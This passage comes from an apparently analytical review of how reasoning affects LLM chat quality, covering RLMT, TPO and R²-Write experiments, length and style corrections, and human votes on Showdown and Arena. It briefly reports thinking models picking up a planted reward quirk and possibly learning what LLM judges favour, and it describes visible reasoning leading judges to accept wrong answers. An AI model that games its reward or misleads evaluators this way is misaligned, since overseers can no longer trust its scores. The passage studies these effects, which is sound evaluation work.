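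By contrast, the AlpacaEval gain could be an artifact of overcorrecting for length. AlpacaEval's reference answers average 2,049 characters. If the two models write about as much on AlpacaEval as on their training prompts, the direct model's answers are usually longer than the reference and the thinking model's are usually shorter. The correction then lowers the direct model's score and raises the thinking model's.

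The other setups give some support to this worry. The researchers tried four combinations of judge, instructions and thought prompt. At each model's best round, the thinking model beat the direct model in all four on the corrected benchmark, by 1.8 to 4.1 points, but in only two on the raw benchmark, Arena-Hard. In the worst case, the thinking model's Arena-Hard win rate peaked at 30.6% then fell to 24.3%, while the direct model reached 33.2%. However, Arena-Hard also has far more coding tasks, and a method trained mostly on other kinds of request may help less there.

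Over the four rounds, thoughts became 30% shorter with the specific prompt and 61% shorter with the generic one while win rates rose, so the gains did not come from more reasoning text.

The gains also did not carry over to arithmetic. After four rounds, the setup in the table scored 70.6% on GSM8K, while a direct model trained on a different set of instructions scored 77.6%. Preference win rates alone would not have shown this difference. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics, and the judge did not check calculations.

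In a separate test, GPT-4 compared the thinking and direct models on 200 instructions in each of 20 categories. Thinking did well in some categories not usually associated with reasoning, such as marketing and health. But the ranking of the categories changed a lot with the judge and the thought prompt, and only mathematics, translation and reasoning problems improved consistently. The improvement in mathematics seems to conflict with the GSM8K result, perhaps partly because the judge compared two solutions instead of checking them against an answer key.

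### Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

Bhaskar and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). Most of their models first learn the format by training on plans and responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, one of each for about 6,000 prompts.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real chatbot users. In GRPO, the algorithm that worked best, the model writes eight outputs per prompt, and a reward model scores only the response in each, not the reasoning. Training then makes outputs that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the rest less likely. The researchers also used DPO and PPO. PPO is an older algorithm that uses a learned estimate of the expected score in place of the average of the eight.

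Each thinking model has a non-thinking counterpart, which learns to imitate the same Gemini responses with the plans deleted, then trains on the same requests with the same reward model. This is a closer match than TPO's because both models start by imitating identical answers, so they have no obvious reason to differ in length or style. The experiment also includes "zero" models, which skip the imitation stage.

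Bhaskar and colleagues used length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval and style control for the second version of Arena-Hard. They describe no length correction for WildBench. The table shows the GRPO results, with the non-thinking score first in each cell.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | WildBench, no correction described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 → 52.3 | 16.3 → 15.9 | 33.2 → 38.1 |
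| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0 → 54.0 | 13.1 → 19.1 | 28.9 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.6 → 58.7 | 19.9 → 22.9 | 42.0 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 41.6 → 50.5 | 16.3 → 20.8 | 37.4 → 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero | 29.8 → 34.0 | 4.5 → 5.6 | −4.8 → 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero | 48.4 → 54.0 | 8.8 → 10.8 | 13.4 → 22.2 |

Across all three algorithms there are 18 matched pairs. The thinking model won all 18 on AlpacaEval, 17 on WildBench and 15 on Arena-Hard. With Llama 3.1 8B, it lost on Arena-Hard under GRPO (15.9 against 16.3) and PPO (10.7 against 11.9), and on WildBench under PPO (21.7 against 23.4). The zero version of Qwen2.5 trained with DPO also lost on Arena-Hard (4.9 against 5.4). All these losses are small, and so are several of the wins, but 50 wins in 54 comparisons would be very unlikely if thinking had no effect.

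The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, thinking added 0.53 in log-odds on AlpacaEval but only 0.18 on Arena-Hard. Style control removes the effect of headings, bold type and lists as well as length, which could reduce the gain for a thinking model that uses more formatting. In the Llama 3.1 8B pair, however, the non-thinking model added more bullet points during training, so formatting can't explain the smaller gain on Arena-Hard for this pair. Bhaskar and colleagues point to the benchmark's many coding and mathematics prompts to explain why their best model trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it.

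Thinking still raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.8% to 51.9%, when GPT-4.1 mini replaced Gemini as the teacher. The gains also persisted with a stronger reward model and with a weaker one.

The training algorithm affected scores more than thinking did. Switching from DPO to GRPO without any thinking raised Llama 3.1 8B from 34.6% to 46.7% on AlpacaEval, about twice the gain from then adding thinking. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied TPO to the same model, it reached 43.5%, less than the GRPO model that doesn't think. Comparing a new reasoning model with an older direct one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning if their training methods also differ.

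### Answer length and the blind human test

Bhaskar and colleagues measured how much the final answers grew during reinforcement learning for one pair of models, the two GRPO models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts, the thinking model's answers grew by 170 words and the other model's by 166.

A four-word difference cannot account for a gain of 5.6 points on AlpacaEval. The length figures measure only changes, so the thinking model could still have been wordier from the start. That seems unlikely, since both models had copied the same responses, and the researchers saw no significant difference between the two models' output lengths in their human test. Length is therefore a poor explanation for this pair's gain. This is also one of the pairs in which the thinking model lost on Arena-Hard. The largest AlpacaEval gain, 13.1 points, came from a pair built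 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the length measurements do not cover.

The human test used 50 randomly chosen WildBench prompts. For each prompt, people ranked answers from the thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama 3.1 8B and from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The thinking version beat the non-thinking version on 62% of prompts and lost on 38%.

That is 31 wins out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 74% (Wilson's method). The interval includes 50%, so the test is compatible with no preference. If people truly preferred the thinking model 62% of the time, a test would need about 135 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is consistent with the language-model judges' verdicts, but it adds only weak evidence.

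Answer length did matter to these raters. The third model gave very short answers, such as a plain list of places to visit with six to eight words on each. Raters liked this for some questions, including mathematics problems, but overall it hurt the model's ranking. Both 8B models gave plenty of detail, so a preference for detail would not favor one over the other.

### Cutting the thinking short

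If thinking improves the answers, shortening it should make them worse. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on the thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B, which normally thinks for about 260 tokens. They ended the thinking early in one condition, and in another they added a sentence telling the model to re-analyze its plan whenever it stopped too soon.

| Thinking | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | WildBench |
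|---|---|---|---|
| None (separately trained partner) | 46.7 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Under 128 tokens | 44.9 | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| About 260 tokens | 52.3 | 15.9 | 38.1 |
| Over 512 tokens | 52.6 | 17.2 | 42.7 |

When its thinking was cut short, the model did worse than its non-thinking counterpart on all three benchmarks, so its answers clearly depend on the text that precedes them. But a model that has always finished its plan may do badly because of the interruption itself, so the drop doesn't measure how much the plan helped.

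In the step from 260 to over 512 tokens, WildBench rose by 4.6 points but length-controlled AlpacaEval rose by only 0.3. We would expect this pattern if extra thinking mostly made the final answers longer. It isn't proof, because the style-controlled Arena-Hard score also rose a little, and WildBench has harder tasks that may reward more planning. Counting the words in the final answers would help to settle the question.

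### The same models on tests with known answers

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on anyone's preference. The table shows how many points thinking added or removed for the four GRPO pairs that went through the imitation stage.

| Starting model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
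| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +5.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −5.5 | −1.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −5.4 | −1.7 | +2.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.8 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −2.9 |

Thinking scored lower in 10 of these 16 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gained the most on AlpacaEval, lost five points in mathematics and four in following checkable instructions. The researchers attribute the drop in instruction following to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting, for example, whether an answer avoids commas.

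One possible explanation is that planning helps with open-ended requests, such as an essay outline or a meal plan, but does little for the recall of facts. Another is that thinking helps a model learn what the reward model scores highly, and the benchmark judges, which are also language models, may score the same things highly. The second explanation doesn't require longer answers. Consistent with it, thinking models in a separate test learned a planted quirk in the reward sooner than their partners. A length correction can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a higher win rate at equal length.

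### When the baseline also reasons

Training can lead the non-thinking model in these experiments to reason. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) followed three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning with thinking mode switched off. As their accuracy rose, their answers became longer and more reflective. When the original model judged which of two answers looked more like thinking text, it picked the trained model's answer over the original non-thinking answer in 94% of pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 86% for the 4-billion and 84% for the 1.7-billion.

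The comparison is harder to interpret when the baseline reasons in its final answer. Both models then reason, so the measured gain understates what reasoning contributes. The baseline's answers also get longer, so a length correction may remove part of the baseline's gain from reasoning. Reasoning in the answer could help explain why TPO's direct model wrote answers nearly twice as long as the thinking model's. *Thinking LLMs* notes that the direct model may work in steps as part of its response. In the RLMT pair with measured lengths, the two models' answers grew by almost the same amount, so the baseline there probably did little or no reasoning in its answers.

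### Reasoning ability and the choice of training

Many published comparisons set a model trained to reason about mathematics against an ordinary chat model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how much such a comparison can confound the effects of different factors. They trained copies of Qwen3 4B with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts. One copy was trained on mathematics problems with a program that checked the final answer, and another on open-ended chat requests with a reward model.

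The two copies scored about the same on MATH-500, at 79.8% and 79.2%, but differed widely in conversation. The copy trained on mathematics had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 29.9%, compared with 61.2% for the copy trained on chat. On Arena-Hard, they scored 64.2% and 79.4% before style control and 62.8% and 77.0% after it, so length and formatting explain very little of the difference.

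The two copies differ in both their training prompts and their reward, and comparing them does not test the effect of thinking. Changing both moved a corrected win rate by 31 points but hardly changed accuracy on MATH-500. Thinking added far less than 31 points in every matched pair. The reward alone accounts for only part of the 31-point gap. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points with mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with prompts from a wider range of subjects.

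Bhaskar and colleagues also found that when they trained the thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics alone, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.7% to 28.5%. Training on chat requests instead raised the win rate to 52.3%.

### Training a model to choose between answers

Another way to improve reasoning is to give the model open-ended questions in a form a program can mark. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They shuffled the two answers and asked the model to reason about which was better. The model earned a reward of 1 for picking the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.

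When the model was trained only on such choices, it began to give very short responses to everything. The researchers therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model answered open-ended prompts and a reward model scored its answers. The baseline received only ordinary training, with the same number of samples and the same computing budget.

The multiple-choice method raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.47 to 40.76 for a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and from 28.99 to 31.29 for an 8-billion-parameter model of the same kind. For Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, which does not reason before answering, the average rose by only 0.50, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 48.30 to 45.47.

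Zhang and colleagues recognized that length bias might explain the gains. They found that final responses were similar in length for the new method and the baseline, and concluded that verbosity was not responsible. This is useful evidence, but comparing overall lengths doesn't correct the win rates for length. Two models with the same average length can still differ in which prompts get the long answers. The check matters most for AlpacaEval, where the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. That benchmark accounts for almost half of the 3.29-point average gain, and the description of the evaluation doesn't mention length control.

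Both models in the main comparison reason before they answer, so the experiment measures the effect of improving the reasoning, not of adding it. The smaller gain for Qwen2.5 suggests that the method works through the reasoning text, but Qwen2.5 differs from the other models in many other ways and started with a much higher AlpacaEval score.

The choice task may also have taught the model what judges like, since deciding 20,000 times which answer people preferred is also how a judge would be trained. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with DPO. Its average reached only 33.77, so the preference data alone were not enough, at least with that algorithm.

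### Larger models on writing tasks

Bhaskar and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger models. Comparisons on larger models are less closely matched. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems. In each cell, the non-thinking score comes first.

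| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Thinking greatly improved results in mathematics but barely changed them in writing, where the gains are between 0.2 and 0.9 points. Only the Qwen3 8B row compares the same model with and without thinking. The other rows compare separately trained models, so differences in training could hide a benefit from thinking or create the appearance of one.

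The writing scores are not corrected for length, so we would expect larger gains than these if thinking had made the answers much longer and the judges had rewarded that. But the judge grades each text by itself against a list of criteria, whereas a win rate comes from comparing two texts directly. Two texts that both deserve an 8 may still differ enough for a reader to prefer one consistently. A gain of half a point in writing score is therefore compatible with RLMT's gain of several points on AlpacaEval.

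Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning text. In mathematics, models often checked their results and abandoned approaches that failed, which helped them reach the right answer. In writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and rarely reviewed their plans.

The researchers built training examples that include revision. A writer model drafts a text, and a judge model scores it and lists its faults. The writer restates those faults as its own thoughts, proposes fixes and rewrites the text. A revision stays in the example only if it raises the score, and the process stops once the text is good enough or after three rounds. They then trained the student model on 3,000 such examples.

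Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the polished final texts alone to test whether the improvement came from the thoughts or just from those texts.

| Qwen3 8B trained on | WritingBench | Research reports, quality (0 to 10) | Expert translation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.84 | 5.98 | 18.80 |
| Final texts only | 76.70 | 6.60 | 20.14 |
| Ordinary reasoning and texts from a larger Qwen3 | 78.82 | 6.60 | 21.70 |
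| Revision thoughts and final texts | 80.71 | 7.19 | 22.70 |

On WritingBench, the polished texts account for 4.9 points of the 8.9-point gain, and the added thoughts account for the other 4.0. As in RLMT, both copies imitate the same answers, so the thoughts are the main difference between them. The revision thoughts added 1.9 points more than ordinary reasoning from a larger model did.

Length could still account for some of those 4.0 points. Liu and colleagues compare the lengths of the reasoning but not of the finished texts, and their grading criteria include completeness, which longer texts satisfy more easily. They also sorted the revisions that had helped on WritingBench, using a version of the model with further reinforcement learning. About 70% were general improvements in qualities such as completeness, clarity and depth, and the other 30% corrected an error or met a requirement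 that the draft had missed.

For research reports, corrections and missed requirements made up 59% of the helpful revisions, so added length is a less likely explanation there. Reports from the model with revision thoughts covered more of the source material's key points than reports from the model trained only on final texts (70.05 against 65.72), but a longer report could do that just by including more. The first model's reports also contradicted slightly fewer key points (2.33 against 2.62), although a longer report has more chances to get something wrong.

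## Human votes on thinking and non-thinking models

Language models judged nearly all the matched experiments on reasoning, and the one blind test with people used only 50 prompts. Voting sites collect thousands of human votes, and some list the same model with and without thinking as separate entries. People vote on answers to their own questions, so the votes can show whether thinking makes a difference that users notice. However, the sites have little control over who votes or what voters ask.

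### Votes during ordinary conversations

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that people cast while using a chat application. Registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can skip before any response appears. If they accept, they see two unlabeled responses to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from another model. They choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

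Longer responses won far more often. Responses 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures don't add up to 100% because some votes were ties. These are raw rates across many models, so a similar pattern would appear if better models happened to write more. A gap of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, is also much larger than the differences in most of the experiments with padded answers.

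Showdown's ranking corrects for differences in length, amount of formatting, and loading time. After these corrections, all three Claude models that Scale AI tested both with and without thinking scored lower with thinking.

| Claude model | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Difference | Expected win rate of the thinking version against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 1,093.6 | 1,067.2 | −26.4 | 46% |
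| Opus 4 | 1,065.8 | 1,039.3 | −26.5 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1,075.0 | 1,032.9 | −42.1 | 44% |

The confidence intervals of the two versions don't overlap for any of the three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Which correction moves the result

Scale AI also published rankings with each correction applied separately. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly outscore it, so several models can share a rank. Each cell gives the rank without thinking, followed by the rank with thinking.

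| Correction | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Formatting only | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 9 |
| Loading time only | 4, 7 | 7, 9 | 4, 8 |
| Length only | 1, 3 | 3, 8 | 3, 9 |
| All three | 2, 3 | 3, 8 | 3, 8 |

Even without correction, thinking did not improve a model's rank on this site, so the corrections had no lead in rank to remove. The two versions of Opus 4.1 tied, as did the two versions of Opus 4, and Sonnet 4 ranked two places lower with thinking.

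Opus 4.1 with thinking fell furthest when Scale AI corrected for loading time, from second place to seventh. Under the length correction, it fell to third. The version without thinking also fell under the loading-time correction, from second to fourth. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the gap between the versions with and without thinking was wider under the length correction than under the loading-time correction. Applying all three corrections gave almost the same ranks as correcting for length alone.

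Scale AI attributes the decline of the thinking versions to their slower responses. Its rankings suggest that length mattered at least as much, but the two effects are hard to separate. Longer responses take longer to load, so correcting for loading time alone also removes part of the effect of length.

If the length correction lowers the thinking versions relative to their non-thinking counterparts, the thinking versions probably gave longer responses. Their final answers may have been longer. Scale AI defines length only as the number of tokens in each response, so it may also have counted the reasoning text. If it did, the correction would penalize a model for text that may not have been part of its answer.

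Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest responses, fell from first to fourth place under the length correction. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth under the formatting correction. Scale AI had noticed that o3 often returned plain text without headings or lists, which put it at a disadvantage with voters who liked formatting.

### Waiting time as a style feature

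Showdown users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they subconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful work. Both responses load side by side, so users can see which one is slower. The delay from hidden reasoning may therefore influence votes even if users never read the reasoning.

If voters reward the delay itself, it makes sense to correct for it, since slow servers shouldn't raise a model's rank. But reasoning also takes time, so correcting for delay can remove credit for any improvement it made to the answer.

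Suppose a model thinks for three seconds about a greeting and for forty seconds about a tax question. The extra thinking improves the tax answer, so the model wins more votes when it is slow. The regression has no measure of quality, so it attributes these wins to loading time and subtracts the value of the better answer from the model's score. A length correction can similarly remove credit for useful detail, but reasoning can improve an answer without making it longer, while it almost always takes more time.

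A thinking version is rarely as fast as its non-thinking counterpart, so few comparisons match the two on speed. The same problem arises when a model's answers are always longer than the reference. The corrected score then depends on the assumption that a second of delay has the same effect for every model, whether the delay comes from reasoning or from waiting for a free server.

A randomized experiment could separate the two effects. If the site delayed some non-thinking responses by twenty seconds, any increase in their win rate would come from the wait alone.

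When Arena explained its style control, it acknowledged that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The control does not adjust for waiting time, so if Arena's voters also favor slower responses, its scores for thinking models include that preference. Showdown's fully corrected scores may instead understate the benefit of thinking.

### Models that search the web

Reasoning models did better in votes on answers that draw on web searches. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12,652 votes that Chatbot Arena users cast between March and May 2025, comparing 13 models with access to web search. The top three models won more than 60% of their comparisons on average, which the researchers took as a sign that reasoning helps. However, the third of these, a version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieves more web content, is not a reasoning model.

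Length could account for some of the lead in these raw win rates, because most of the reasoning models wrote longer answers and voters preferred longer answers. The length coefficient was 0.334 for all prompts, compared with 0.249 in Arena's earlier analysis of ordinary chat. At 0.334, a one-unit advantage in the rescaled length feature would give a model a 58% chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

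The coefficient was only 0.156 for factual lookups such as "Who invented lambda calculus?", which would make that chance 54%. Answers to these questions averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis and 423 for creative writing. Length still had a statistically significant effect on votes for every type of request. Using a single length coefficient for all prompts would therefore correct too much for length on factual lookups and too little on some other requests.

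Perplexity had two reasoning models with close non-reasoning relatives. In each cell, the score of the non-reasoning model comes first.

| | Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar and Sonar Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in votes, all prompts | 63.7% → 66.6% | 55.8% → 60.1% |
| Win rate, factual lookup and synthesis | 59.9% → 68.8% | 54.8% → 58.8% |
| Win rate, other prompts | 66.7% → 65.0% | 56.8% → 61.3% |
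| Accuracy on SimpleQA, short factual questions | 93.2% → 91.8% | 91.8% → 92.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, second version | 43.4% → 28.3% | 36.2% → 29.1% |

The gains over all prompts are 2.9 and 4.3 points, and the confidence intervals overlap in both pairs. The only clear gain in votes is Sonar Reasoning Pro's 8.9 points on prompts that ask for facts or a summary of facts. These prompts include the lookups on which length had the least effect, so a preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain the gain. Better accuracy doesn't obviously explain it either, since the two models scored about the same on SimpleQA. However, every model scored close to the maximum on that test, so the two may still differ on harder questions.

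Unlike the other reasoning models, Sonar Reasoning was not especially wordy, so length is a weak explanation for its small lead over Sonar. Both reasoning models also cited fewer sources than related models, although voters tended to prefer answers with more citations.

The order reversed on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge. The reasoning models scored 15.1 and 7.1 points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. Arena-Hard also differs from the human votes in its prompts, which are mostly hard technical ones that users wrote for models without search. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models in each pair may also differ in training.

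### The Search Arena result after correction

How reasoning models rank depends on which features the correction includes. Arena published a first analysis in April 2025, based on 7,000 of the votes. When it controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Reasoning, all reasoning models, shared first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first even though its answers were nearly twice as long as those of most Perplexity and OpenAI models. The confidence intervals were still wide, which makes shared ranks more likely.

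When Arena controlled for length, the number of citations and the kinds of sources together, the top six models all lost points and the rest hardly changed. Miroyan and colleagues applied the same controls to the full data and got a similar result. The scores moved closer together, particularly those of Perplexity's top three models, only two of which reason.

The joint correction doesn't show how much of the change comes from length, and it may remove credit that a model deserves. A model that finds and reads more relevant pages can cite more sources and cover more of the question, and Miroyan and colleagues note that factuality and coverage may be related to citations. They describe their whole analysis as correlational. On this evidence, the reasoning models still lead in web search after a correction for length alone, at least in the early data, but much of the difference between closely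 related models disappears with broader controls.

### Difficult prompts and expert prompts

Scale AI had a language model rate each Showdown prompt from 1 to 5 according to the education a person would need to answer it. "What is the capital of France?" would rate a 1 and an Olympiad problem a 5. In direct comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking versions of the Claude models, the thinking version won more often on prompts rated 4 or 5. On easier prompts, thinking made little difference.

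Most Showdown prompts had a rating of 3 or lower. Only 12.4% were about coding and 4.0% were reasoning problems, while the most common tasks included open questions, small talk and writing requests. Scale AI concludes that difficult prompts were too rare for thinking to improve the overall ranking. It mentions no length correction for the direct comparisons, so longer answers may explain part of the advantage on difficult prompts. The rating is also an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a prompt needs, since a question about a rare disease may require a medical degree but only a single remembered fact.

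Arena's *Studying the Frontier* took another approach to difficulty, comparing each model's score on "expert" prompts with its score on general prompts. Expert prompts make up about 5.5% of all prompts, and Arena selects them for depth of reasoning and specificity. The analysis used votes up to December 1, 2025, with style control, and covered 139 models with scores of at least 1,300. The median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, and the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower.

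These figures measure how a model's score differs between general and expert prompts, not how turning on thinking changes its score on either. Suppose a model without thinking scores 1,420 on general prompts and 1,410 on expert prompts, an expert advantage of −10. With thinking, it scores 1,400 and 1,410, an advantage of +10. The expert advantage has risen by 20 points only because thinking lowered the general score; the expert score is unchanged.

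The medians also come from different models, 42 with thinking and 97 without. Thinking models tend to be newer, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on expert prompts than older ones. At Google, the average advantage was +16 for thinking models and −29 for non-thinking models, but the non-thinking group includes the open-weight Gemma models, which did badly on expert prompts. Differences in model age and size could explain much of such a gap.

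The pattern reverses when Claude Opus 4.5 is compared with and without thinking. Its expert advantage was +85 without thinking, the highest of any model, and +52 with thinking. Without thinking, it scored 1,460 on general prompts and 1,545 on expert prompts. To match that expert score, the thinking version would have needed a general score of about 1,493, 33 points above the non-thinking version's. The two versions are only seven places apart in Arena's general ranking of November 2026, so the real difference was probably smaller. If so, thinking lowered the model's score on expert prompts, where it should have helped most.

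### Paired versions on Arena in November 2026

More recent votes favor thinking for some models and not for others. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on November 22, based on 9.2 million votes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 at high reasoning effort and 1,496 in its plain version, while Opus 4.7 scored 1,501 and 1,494. The high-effort entries appear to be the ones Arena previously labeled "thinking".

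A seven-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%. An 80% chance of detecting such a small preference would require about 20,000 direct votes, and Arena's overview doesn't give margins of error. The scores are probably style-controlled, since style control is the default for text.

For older pairs, ranks are available.

| Model | Rank with thinking | Rank without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 54 |
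| Grok 4.1 | 60 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 128 | 153 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 135 | 131 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 165 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 169 | 186 |
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025) | 173 | 136 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 194 | 183 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 312 | 257 |

The thinking version ranks higher in eight Claude pairs, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7. The non-thinking version ranks higher in three Qwen3 pairs and in the Grok 4 Fast, MiMo and Olmo pairs. The DeepSeek pairs are split. The Qwen3 and Olmo developers released the two versions as separate models, so differences in training could explain those pairs' results, while the Claude pairs come closer to isolating the effect of thinking.

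Three of those Claude models, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, score higher with thinking on Arena but lower with thinking on Showdown. Showdown's loading-time correction can't be the only reason for the difference, because thinking gave these models no advantage there even in the uncorrected ranking.

The mix of prompts is a more likely reason. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classified 37% of prompts from mid-2025 as hard and 26% as coding, about twice the share of coding prompts on Showdown. If a thinking version won 58% of comparisons on difficult prompts and 49% on all others, it would win 49.9% overall when 10% of prompts were difficult and 52.3% when 37% were.

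The two sites also measure length differently. Showdown uses the plain difference in tokens, while Arena uses a proportional one, so Showdown penalizes a model more than Arena does for an extra 500 tokens in a very long answer.

Arena's mix of prompts has continued to change. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from one-to-one chats that it turns into comparisons. These chats tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. If thinking helps most with such prompts, a thinking version could gain on its non-thinking counterpart even if neither model changes.

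Arena publishes text rankings with and without style control. Comparing the gap between the thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model in the two rankings would show how much of the advantage of thinking is associated with length and formatting.

### Who votes, and what they notice

People on these sites choose whether to vote. On Showdown, 89% of users had at least some college education and the median age was 31. About 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer, so the votes don't come from a small group of enthusiasts. But the results are weak evidence about people who skip comparisons or who use models mainly for long professional tasks.

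Showdown users also choose the model they are talking to. Someone with a difficult problem may pick a thinking version, which will already have written the earlier replies when a comparison appears. Scale AI's formula adjusts for any general advantage of the model already in use, but it doesn't adjust separately for thinking versions or for the kinds of users who choose them.

Earlier turns also affect votes on Arena. After a vote, a user can continue with two new models, both given the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse in them than in the first round, while ChatGPT-4o did about equally well and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A model's score therefore depends partly on how long users continue their conversations, a factor unrelated to answer length.

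Most users can't or don't check everything they read. When three experts reviewed 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is legitimate because only the user knows what they wanted.

Search Arena voters failed to distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues checked whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same association (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues also found that reasoning models filter out irrelevant sources before they answer. Voters who don't open the links may give the models no credit for this, and may even prefer the answer with the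 longer list of sources.

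## Experiments in which the judge sees the reasoning

A judge that can see a model's reasoning may reward the reasoning for being long and for seeming careful. Correcting for the length of the final answer does not account for either effect.

Suppose two models give the same forty-word answer about a damp basement, and one also shows 600 words of reasoning. If the length correction counts only the final answers, the lengths are equal, so any reward the judge gives for the visible reasoning stays in the score. If it counts the whole output, the reasoning model's text is longer on almost every prompt, so a regression can't reliably separate the effect of length from other differences between the models.

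### Visible reasoning behind short factual answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how visible reasoning affects judges when factual answers are only a few words long and hardly vary in length. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered factual questions and mathematics problems, 500 from each dataset. Up to ten judges then assessed each answer, once on its own and once with the reasoning. Without writing any reasoning of its own, each judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

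The table shows the share of wrong answers that six of the judges accepted on Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions. The shares are calculated from the error rates that Tu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Qwen3 8B's wrong answers, without → with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% → 81% | 30% → 93% |
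| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Tu and colleagues classify the last three judges as strong, based on their size and their own accuracy on such questions. When the judges could see Qwen3 8B's reasoning, the weak ones accepted more of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude accepted far fewer.

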